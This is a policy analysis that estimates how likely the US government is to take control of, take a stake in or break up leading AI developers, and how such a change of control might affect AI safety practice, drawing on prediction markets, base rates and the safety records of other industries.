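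A distant deadline makes a wrong price harder to correct. In April, a contract that paid $1 if there was no takeover cost 62 cents. A trader who thought the chance of a takeover was 30% would expect an average payout of 70 cents, but she would have to wait until January 2030 for the money. Her expected return would be about 3.3% a year, which may be no better than a government bond's unless the exchange pays interest on the position. Someone betting on a takeover could be paid much sooner, because the contract settles as soon as one happens. Both effects could keep the market's implied chance of a takeover above what well-informed traders believe.

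Prices for government shareholdings moved even more. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* reports that the price fell from 26% to 16% in three days in May 2026, although Anthropic had recently agreed to work with the Energy Department and let the government test its models before release. The following month, the price for a government stake in OpenAI rose from 14% to 64% within days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. Public statements drove much of that rise, and no law had changed. In late September, Trump still said only that he "might" take shares in the leading labs.

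Kalshi's contract on shareholdings counts warrants if the parties publicly report them as equivalent to equity, but it excludes loans. The contract could therefore resolve yes on a rescue like Chrysler's in 1980 because of the warrants, even though the loan guarantees gave the government its vetoes.

A market price can fall because less time remains before the deadline, even if nobody has changed their mind. Vanzo, an investment writer, notes that the odds of the government nationalizing SpaceX by January 2027 fell from about 11% in August 2025 to roughly 4% in mid-2026. A constant monthly risk would have produced about the same drop.

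Traders' estimates for different time horizons are not always consistent. In early 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of a top US lab being nationalized by 2030 at 42%, and the chance of the United States or Britain nationalizing a frontier lab by 2035 at 45%. The second question covers an extra country and five more years. At a constant annual risk, a 42% chance over the first five years would become about 66% over ten. The two estimates are compatible only if nearly all the risk comes before 2030.

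### What AI's own record can and can't tell a forecaster

A forecaster who distrusts these prices might start from the developers' own history. Four leading developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026 make 16 firm-years, with no takeovers. Laplace's rule is the method applied earlier to American takeovers since 1952, which adds one imaginary year with a takeover and one without. A similar method, the Jeffreys prior, adds half of each:

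Laplace: (0 + 1)/(16 + 2) ≈ 5.6% per firm per year

Jeffreys: (0 + 0.5)/(16 + 1) ≈ 2.9% per firm per year

These rates give a 25% and a 14% chance, respectively, that a single developer is taken over within five years. Strictly, these methods require the forecaster to lower the rate after each further year without a takeover, which reduces the chances to 23% and 13%.

The choice of method nearly doubles the estimate because the record contains no takeovers, so the only ones in the calculation are hypothetical ones that the method adds. Even if the true risk were 17% a year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no takeovers in 16 firm-years. The record is therefore compatible with a five-year risk anywhere from almost zero to about 60%.

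The record from 2023 to 2026 may contain even less information than that. A war or a new president would affect all four developers at once, so it is closer to four observations than 16. Applying Laplace's rule to four years without a takeover anywhere in the industry gives 1/6, or about 17% a year, and a 60% chance of at least one takeover in five years. These figures also shouldn't be used as forecasts.

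### Starting from the historical rates

The historical record is much longer but concerns other kinds of companies. The rates from earlier sections produce very different starting points.

| Historical rate | Per year | Over five years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American company, ordinary years | 0.006% | 0.03% | Takeover of one named company |
| Large American company, crisis years | 0.5% | 2.5% if the crisis lasted | Takeover of one named company |
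| Democracies with oil, ordinary years | Just under 1% | Just under 5% | Nationalization of a country's oil |
| Healthy American companies since 1952 | 1.3% | 6.4% | Hostile takeover of at least one, anywhere in the country |
| Other rich countries since 2022 | 3% | 14% | At least one intervention per country, mostly against foreign owners |

These rates measure different events, so averaging them would make no sense. They are most useful for showing how much higher the risk is in a crisis than in an ordinary year. A forecast for AI developers should therefore treat crises separately, by estimating how likely each trigger is and how likely a takeover would be if that trigger occurred.

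### A worked example with triggers

Suppose the question is whether, at any time from 2027 through 2031, federal officials will run at least one leading American developer or gain the power to overrule its managers on core decisions. The inputs below are illustrative judgments informed by the history, and readers with better evidence should replace them.

- **A major war.** The United States entered three wars between 1917 and 1950 in which it took over companies. Three in 110 years gives about a 13% chance in five years, and the middle input is a little lower because there has been no such war since. The chance of a takeover during one is very uncertain. The government seized railroads in all three wars but left most large companies alone.
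- **A defied order.** A developer refuses a compulsory military order. Smith & Wesson and Montgomery Ward both lost control of their businesses after defying the government, but an AI developer would probably comply under protest.
- **An accident or theft worse than any in 2026.** The breaches that year led to investigations and threats of penalties, so the chance of a takeover after a worse one is fairly low.
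- **Financial failure.** Schneier and Sanders point to Nvidia's slumping shares and the fall in SpaceX's within weeks of its listing. The chance of a takeover is modest because a single failed lab would probably find private buyers.
- **No trigger.** If one in ten hostile takeovers of healthy American companies involved an AI developer, the 1.3% yearly rate would become 0.13%, or about 0.7% over five years. This row also has to cover ownership laws that Congress passes without a crisis.

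Each row multiplies the chance of the trigger by the chance of a takeover if the trigger happens. The three numbers in each cell are the low, middle and high inputs.

| Trigger | Chance it happens | Chance of takeover if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major war | 3 / 10 / 20% | 5 / 20 / 60% | 0.15 / 2 / 12% |
| Defied order | 1 / 5 / 15% | 5 / 20 / 40% | 0.05 / 1 / 6% |
| Worse accident or theft | 10 / 20 / 40% | 1 / 5 / 15% | 0.1 / 1 / 6% |
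| Financial failure | 5 / 20 / 40% | 2 / 10 / 25% | 0.1 / 2 / 10% |
| No trigger | | | 0.1 / 0.7 / 3% |

If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is one minus the chance of escaping all of them. With the middle inputs, that is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.993) ≈ 6.5%

The estimate is 0.5% with the low inputs and about 32% with the high inputs. A sensible forecaster's range would be narrower, because either extreme requires every input to be wrong in the same direction.

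The estimate treats these events as independent only to keep the calculation simple. A war over Taiwan could bankrupt a developer by cutting off its chips, and it would also make officials more likely to seize a company that defied them. A fuller model would have separate rows for such combinations.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values shows where better evidence would help. The five inputs below have the largest effects on the estimate.

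| Input changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover if there is a major war | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Takeover if a developer fails financially | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Chance of financial failure | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| Chance of a major war | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Takeover without any trigger | 6.0% | 8.7% |

The estimate depends most on how likely the government would be to seize an AI developer in a major war. If AI is as essential as the railroads were, and the companies cannot coordinate or deliver what the military needs, 60% may be reasonable. If several developers compete for military contracts, as they did in 2026, 5% is closer. The Iran conflict is weak evidence for the lower figure.

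The same method can be used to update the estimate as events occur. If a major war began, its probability would become 100% and the middle estimate would rise from 6.5% to about 24%, even if nothing else changed. If a leading developer ran out of money, the estimate would rise to about 14%.

Kalshi's 40% is difficult to reproduce this way. Adjusted to 2027 through 2029, the middle estimate is about 4%, and even the high inputs give only 21%. Reaching 40% by changing only the war inputs would require roughly a 50% chance of a major war by the end of 2029 and a 75% chance that it led to a takeover. Kalshi's question covers many more companies, which explains some of the gap. The rest reflects either a real disagreement about the risk or an unreliable price, since only $419 had been traded.

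### Separate estimates for five outcomes

Planners might also care about outcomes other than a takeover. The next table gives illustrative estimates for at least one leading American developer by the end of 2031. The rows overlap, so adding them would double-count some cases.

| Outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order restricting a model's use or release | 60% | 85% | 95% |
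| Federal shareholding of any size | 14% | 35% | 64% |
| Operational control | 0.5% | 6.5% | 32% |
| Majority federal ownership | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9% |
| Breakup that separates or splits a developer | 0.05% | 0.9% | 8% |

For orders, one of the four years from 2023 to 2026 included a clear case, the June order to Anthropic. Laplace's rule therefore gives (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33% a year, and 87% over five years. The Jeffreys prior gives 83% over five years. Both estimates still rest on a very short record, though it includes an actual case.

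The low and high figures for shareholdings come from the OpenAI stake question, whose price moved between them in June 2026. The middle figure is a judgment, raised by the roughly 40 federal deals since 2025 and OpenAI's apparent willingness, and lowered by the lack of a completed deal with any leading developer.

The ownership row is based on the takeover calculation and the assumption that the government would become the majority owner in half of the rescues, half of the takeovers without a trigger and a tenth of the rest. In wartime, the government usually let the owners keep title and later returned the business. In 2008 and 2009, it ended up with most of the shares in three of the five large companies it took over.

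The breakup estimate is the chance that a case against a developer reaches a remedy or settlement in time (5%, 15% or 40%), multiplied by the chance that such a case ends in a breakup. Crandall's record suggests that the second chance is about 1% or 6%, depending on which cases count, and the three recent failures against technology companies are consistent with a chance as high as 20%. A forced sale of Chrome or Instagram would not count as a breakup. The row also excludes a breakup by statute, which would need a separate estimate of what Congress might do.

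## What happened to safety in other industries when the owner changed

No government has seized or broken up a leading AI developer, so evidence on how a change of control affects safety must come from other industries. Researchers have studied nuclear plants, water utilities, factories and nursing homes, and there are rougher figures for Venezuela's oil refineries. The results are mixed, largely because some owners lose far more from an accident than others.

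### Nuclear plants that changed hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Before the sales, regulators set prices that covered a plant's costs. Afterwards, a plant sold its electricity at market prices and earned nothing while it was shut down. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

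Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors utilities sold with the change over the same years at those they kept, to remove nationwide trends. She looked at fires, unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also ran more, with generation up 10 percentage points according to research she cites.

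Hausman suspects that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because a long shutdown would cost them a lot of profit. That incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. It might disappear at a plant that is due to close soon, because the owner has few future profits to protect.

Lei and Tsai reanalysed one of Hausman's measures, emergency shutdowns, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The sales probably did not make routine safety worse, but the evidence that they improved it is fragile.

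Neither analysis can measure the risk of a meltdown. If each of 50 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of at least one meltdown over ten years is about 5%. Doubling the risk raises that to only about 10%, so ten years without a meltdown would be very weak evidence that the new owners had not doubled the risk.

*Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) notes that the sellers were investor-owned companies. The sales are therefore evidence about how private owners respond to a different source of income, but they don't show whether a government would run a reactor more safely.

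### Public and private operators under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private operators doing the same work. It used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and almost 89% of the utilities. It controlled for differences such as past violations and local poverty.

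| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, water | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations, water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
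| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro assume that an operator complies when compliance costs less than the expected penalty for a violation. In an invented example, pollution equipment costs $1.1 million and the fine for not having it is $5 million. A private plant with a 25% chance of being fined would buy the equipment because its expected fine is $1.25 million, while a public plant with a 20% chance would not, because its expected fine is $1 million.

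Public managers may also need politicians to approve the money for the equipment, and they can ask them for an exemption instead. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation. Regulators have their own reasons to be lenient with public bodies, since a fine on a city's water utility falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and closing the utility is rarely realistic.

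The main weakness of this evidence is that none of it compares the same facility under different owners. Governments may own the facilities that are hardest to run, because they often provide essential services that nobody else will. Most of the public power plants and water utilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to all types of large facilities, the difference between public and private ones was no longer significant.

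Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability. Evidence from Swedish nursing homes is more mixed. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* reports that private homes had fewer staff than public homes but did better on measures of how they delivered care.

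### Venezuela's oil company after the dismissals

The state had owned Venezuela's oil company, PDVSA, since 1976, so President Hugo Chávez could gain control without nationalizing it. In 2003, after his opponents called a strike, the company dismissed nearly 18,000 workers, about 45% of its payroll. By December, the company insisted it had almost fully recovered, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003).

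Its later accident record was poor. Fox News (2014) reports that an insurer's engineers counted 222 accidents at the Paraguaná refining complex in 2011, including 100 with fires. A manager dismissed in 2003 recalled that before the strike there were fewer than five a year. A more than fortyfold increase is hard to believe, and he may have counted only serious accidents. In August 2012, an explosion at the complex's Amuay refinery killed 48 people, according to Time.

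PDVSA's own accident figures are hard to use. The company had registered only 19 accidents in the first half of 2012, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela oil blast evidence of deteriorating infrastructure*, but its data showed 519 accidents and 24 deaths for the full year, according to the Monitor's *What was behind Venezuela's deadly oil refinery explosion?*. The two accident totals must use different definitions. The death count is lower than the toll of the refinery explosion alone, perhaps because PDVSA counted only employees.

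If PDVSA's 145,000 employees each worked 2,000 hours a year, 24 deaths would be roughly 0.08 per million hours, compared with 0.031 in the 2012 safety survey by ARPEL, a Latin American oil industry association. The gap would be smaller if the 24 deaths included contractors, because this estimate leaves out their hours.

A Venezuelan think tank also ranked PDVSA as more dangerous than the state oil companies of Mexico, Colombia and Brazil. Former PDVSA employees helped write that report, and the Mexican data are doubtful. Claims Journal (2015) notes that Mexico's Pemex reported 0.38 lost-time injuries per million hours for 2014, whereas industry data for Mexico, nearly all from Pemex, had shown 6.98 in 2012. If the ranking is right, state ownership alone can't explain why PDVSA was more dangerous, because all four companies were state-owned.

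The dismissals are one possible cause. Another is PDVSA's spending on social programs, which rose from less than $1.6 billion in 2004 to $10.4 billion in 2011 and may have left less for maintenance. The government replied that the company had spent $6 billion on refinery maintenance in five years, and its own investigation blamed the explosion on sabotage. By then PDVSA had more than twice as many staff as in 2001, so if staffing contributed to the accidents, the problem was probably lost experience rather than a shortage of workers.

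### Private buyouts of nursing homes and factories

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms acquired 1,674. The researchers measured deaths among 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients during the stay and for 90 days afterwards.

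Compared with other nursing homes over time, acquired homes had an estimated 2% increase in deaths. But the acquired homes had started to take healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using patients' tendency to choose the nearest home, whoever owns it, and their estimate rose to 11%, or roughly 1.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

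The increase in deaths also appeared among the largest chains, whose size hadn't changed, so consolidation alone doesn't explain it. The main weakness of this evidence is that buyers choose which homes to buy, so the results might not hold for the homes they passed over.

*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern among long-stay residents. Emergency visits and avoidable hospital admissions increased at 302 homes acquired by private equity relative to 9,562 other for-profit homes. *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues, 2020) compared 11,470 homes and found no significant difference in COVID-19 deaths by owner, but private equity homes were less likely to have a week's supply of masks and gowns. An owner can cut spending on preparing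 for emergencies for years without any visible effect on safety. The literature is still small, and *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 eligible studies published since 2000.

By contrast, workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched 13,452 workplaces to 244 companies bought between 1997 and 2007. Annual injuries per employee fell by 11–15% relative to similar workplaces. Employers recorded the injuries themselves, which makes the data less reliable, but government inspectors making surprise visits also found fewer violations after buyouts.

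Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had monitored operations more closely. Safety improved less where the buyout left the company with more debt. An earlier version of the paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), found no decline in injuries at companies that were already private before the buyout. The safety gains may therefore have come partly from escaping the stock market's pressure for short-term profits.

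Whether owners lose money when safety is poor may explain why the two sets of results differ. A factory owner can lose money through fines and a lower sale price if workers get hurt. In nursing homes, the government pays about three-quarters of the bill, and patients often can't judge the care or easily go elsewhere.

### The new owner and the way control changed

These cases combine three things that could affect safety: the kind of owner, the owner's incentives and the upheaval of the change itself.

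| Case | Kind of owner | What else changed | Effect on measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Private before and after | Income depended on running the plant | Improved, or no clear change |
| US power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Public and private side by side | Nothing | Public operators broke more rules |
| PDVSA | State before and after | Mass dismissals, money diverted | Probably much worse |
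| Nursing homes | Private before and after | More debt, fewer assistants' hours | Worse |
| Listed companies | Private before and after | Closer monitoring, more debt | Improved |

Only the second row provides evidence about public ownership itself, and that comparison involves no change of owner. None of these cases shows how safety changed after a state took over a private company, which is what a forecaster of AI nationalization most wants to know.

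The evidence suggests that the kind of owner matters less than the owner's incentives and treatment of staff. Four of the five cases had the same broad kind of owner throughout, yet safety improved in some and got worse in others. PDVSA is the clearest warning about how a government runs a company, because the state already owned it when its safety record apparently collapsed. A government that took over a firm but kept its staff and maintenance budget might avoid most of that damage, though the firm would still face the weaker enforcement that Konisky and Teodoro found.

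### Mechanisms, and how far they apply to AI

**Budgets and production pressure** can harm safety under any owner. PDVSA had to pay for social programs, and the nursing homes had to pay interest. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes research that found a correlation between financial pressure and poor safety records in air and rail, though the cause was unclear. The same research found that competition sometimes led companies to spend more on maintenance, because breakdowns had become more expensive. These pressures should affect AI developers too, but could help or harm safety depending on whether the owner pays for accidents. If a model mostly harms outsiders, its owner's position is closer to that of a nursing home owner than a reactor owner.

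**The loss of experienced staff** doesn't depend on safety rules, so this mechanism should apply to AI developers too. Regulators' experience also matters, although its measured effect is small. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that doubling nuclear inspectors' experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points.

**An independent regulator that can punish the owner** is the mechanism AI most clearly lacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees operators' finances, staffing, quality assurance and emergency plans. In 2001, when ownership of the industry was consolidating, the NRC listed possible cost-cutting as a plant safety issue and reviewed its own process for transferring licences. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that had gone through longer licence reviews later reported fewer safety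 events. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for many other factors.

No American AI developer needs a federal operating licence that a safety inspector can suspend. Profit may have made reactor owners careful only while an unsafe plant risked closure, so Hausman's encouraging result applies poorly to AI developers. The finding that regulators punish public bodies less also depends on there being rules to enforce. The government's reluctance to punish itself, which underlies that finding, could be worse where the rules are new or voluntary.

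**Secrecy** makes safety problems harder to correct. PDVSA did not publish the results of its investigations into refinery failures, according to Argus Media. Among American water utilities, the gap between public and private operators was about twice as large for testing and reporting violations as for health violations. Secrecy could do more damage in AI because outsiders can't check a developer's claims against a long record of comparable accident counts.

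**A disruptive transition** can cause accidents before the new owner has time to improve anything. A ruptured valve killed two workers at PDVSA's El Palito refinery soon after it restarted in 2003, according to LatinNews' *PDVSA embarassed and embattled*. Even in the orderly buyouts that Cohn and colleagues studied, injuries began to fall only in the second year. Preliminary results from the Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) show injuries falling about two years after a company adopts an employee share plan. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

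## What a change of control would do to safety work at an AI developer

Safety practice at an AI developer depends on six decisions: when to train and release a model, which tests count, who may see the results, what uses to refuse, how to secure the weights, and who can object. In other industries, an owner's incentives and treatment of staff seem to have mattered more to safety than whether the owner was public or private. At an AI developer, much would also depend on which of these decisions the new owner took over.

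### Who makes these decisions now

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with training or release. If their case rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

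Anthropic publishes these assessments as Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions. At least 200 employees see the full version. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that could largely automate AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

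Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A government that took the Class T share, which carries the right to elect most of the directors, would therefore gain control of that policy.

Federal officials have a smaller role for now. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can then choose to submit covered models for review before release (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

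### The same decisions under four forms of control

| Decision | Anthropic today | Binding order | Minority stake | Full state control | Breakup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to train and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Officials can delay a release or, with wider powers, training | Company, unless the stake carries a veto | Officials | Each new company |
| Which tests count | Company, plus voluntary federal tests | Officials, for the risks the order covers | Company | Officials, who may also want to use the model | Each new company |
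| Who may see results | Staff; the public sees a redacted version | Officials can keep their own reasons secret | Company | Mostly people with security clearances | Each new company |
| What uses to refuse | Company | Officials can ban uses or users | Company, perhaps under pressure | Officials | Each new company; customers can pick the laxer one |
| How to secure the weights | Company | Officials can set a minimum | Company | Security agencies | Each new company, with more copies to protect |
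| Who can object | Staff, board and trust | The company can also sue | Same as today, plus the government as shareholder | Staff, through official channels | Staff, who can also move to the other company |

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a binding order can change. It took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, which would have included any who were testing the models for safety.

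Officials also decided who got access back. They let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to reportedly more than 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so it is hard to judge whether it made anyone safer.

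A small government shareholding would change much less. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation and a safety delay cut the company's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4.3 billion. That loss is small relative to the federal budget, so it probably wouldn't stop officials from ordering a delay they thought necessary. A golden share that let the government veto releases would have a much larger effect.

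### The case that state control would help

Some of the best arguments for a stronger government role come from the developers. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). A single state project would have no domestic rivals.

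Security might improve too. The research organization RAND grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The fourth level is meant to stop states. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, but does not promise to reach it alone. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, RAND also found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

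The government can also stop activities quickly, as it did in June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that officials could use similar powers to ban other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

These are good arguments for a government that can impose binding rules on every developer, but weaker arguments for owning one. A government could use licences to stop a dangerous training run, and its security agencies could help protect the model weights, without owning the company. Ownership adds to these powers only if officials need to direct the research themselves.

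A national project would not end the race with China. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a US national project, because the project would give fewer people access to dangerous models. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. On these ratings, someone who worries mostly about terrorists has more reason to want a state project than someone who worries mostly about losing control of AI. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has run such a project.

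### The case that it would do harm

A government that controlled an AI developer could put military needs ahead of caution, especially if a military or intelligence agency ran the project. The government's roles as user and judge of AI models are already in some tension. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA is using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models have hacking abilities that call for special review. An agency that relied on a model would have a reason to play down its dangers, and owning the developer would strengthen that reason.

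Secrecy is probably the most serious objection. Days after the June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact whatever national security restrictions require, and its outside reviewers would not see anything the law forbids it to share. If the government classified the whole project, those redactions could cover most of a Risk Report. A classified model would also have far fewer outside testers like the Amazon researchers who reportedly found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

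This objection is hard to separate from the case for better security, because measures that keep spies away from a model can also keep independent researchers away.

Concentrated power is another concern. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can do most research, developers should prevent even their own chief executives from getting around the rules on using models. In a state project, the president would hold the equivalent position and may be able to fire whoever enforces the rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to reject new training runs. It also recommends letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and separating the people who measure risks from those who manage them. These are sensible ways to organize a project, but the proposals are not evidence that a president would respect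 them.

In jhallard's thought experiment, safety researchers leave, and the resulting reorganizations slow all the remaining safety work. jhallard also worries that if labs compete for government favour, "safety norms bend toward whatever the current administration wants to hear."

Private companies lose safety staff too. Senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded a rival, Anthropic. But if a state project had absorbed the whole industry, researchers who left it might have nowhere else to do safety work.

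Binding rules and government help with security seem safer overall than full state control. They offer many of the same benefits and leave some people outside the project who can criticize it. State control could become the safer choice if companies defied the rules, or if a model became so dangerous that almost nobody should have access to it.

### Safety after a breakup

A breakup would leave each new company with a smaller safety budget, and each would have to pay for the same basic tests and filters. To use invented figures, suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety, including $300 million on tests and filters that every developer needs. If a court splits it into two equal companies, each has $500 million and spends $300 million on its own tests and filters. Together they have $400 million left for all other safety work, compared with $700 million before. The court could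 reduce this loss by making the companies share their existing tools.

A bigger worry is that a breakup could intensify racing. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a court divided Anthropic into two companies with the same weights and similar staff, neither could meet that condition, so the company's strongest remaining promise to slow down would no longer apply.

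However, a breakup would prevent any single board or official from controlling the most capable model. A researcher whose managers ignored a warning could take a job at the other company, and each company would have a commercial reason to expose the other's failures. This benefit would be largest if one developer had pulled far ahead. In today's market, where several companies have similar models, a split would add one more competitor and do little to spread power.

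The effect on safety work also depends on the type of breakup. Separating Google DeepMind from Google's cloud business would leave DeepMind's safety teams intact, though they might have to pay more for computing power.

### What fear of seizure can do in advance

A developer that expects a takeover may change its behaviour long before one happens. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that telling the government would raise the chance of seizure by one percentage point. If the owners expect a seizure to cost them 30% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, honesty has an expected cost of

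0.01 × 0.30 × $1.4 trillion = $4.2 billion

The percentages are invented, but they show how even a small risk of seizure could discourage a company from sharing bad news or from running the test at all. The voluntary federal tests are especially vulnerable because a company can stop taking part.

Developers may have learned this lesson from the June order, which came three days after Fable 5's release and reportedly followed a warning about a flaw. There is no public evidence that any company has shared less since then. Anthropic responded by working more closely with officials and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A predictable process would reduce the incentive to hide problems, because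 a company could report a flaw without expecting to lose the whole product overnight.

Developers might also try to win officials' favor by taking on military work or dropping rules that officials dislike. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report noting that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now pursue it. Fear of seizure could explain some of this change, but so could the money from military contracts.

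Fear of seizure or breakup could also improve safety. A company that believes it would lose its independence after a serious accident has a strong reason to prevent one, but an equally strong reason to conceal one. The effect may therefore depend on how likely outsiders are to find out about an accident.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic changed its best-known safety commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use of Claude. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed Anthropic not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The new version removed that language.

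Anthropic's old promise of strict safeguards was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

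The company's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Another reason, Williams and Freund explain, was that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Fear of seizure also discourages honest assessments.

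*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, reports that Anthropic also said its old policy was out of step with Washington's dislike of regulation, so by the company's own account, politics played some part in the change.

Critics object to both the decision and the way Anthropic had presented the original promise. Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that the company will release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies a release would attract less attention. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company must answer for breaking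 a promise even if breaking it was right. Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to the Pentagon's pressure and stressed that both became news the same day. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the two were unrelated, though someone close to the company would have reason to deny a link. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also doubted that military pressure was the cause, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

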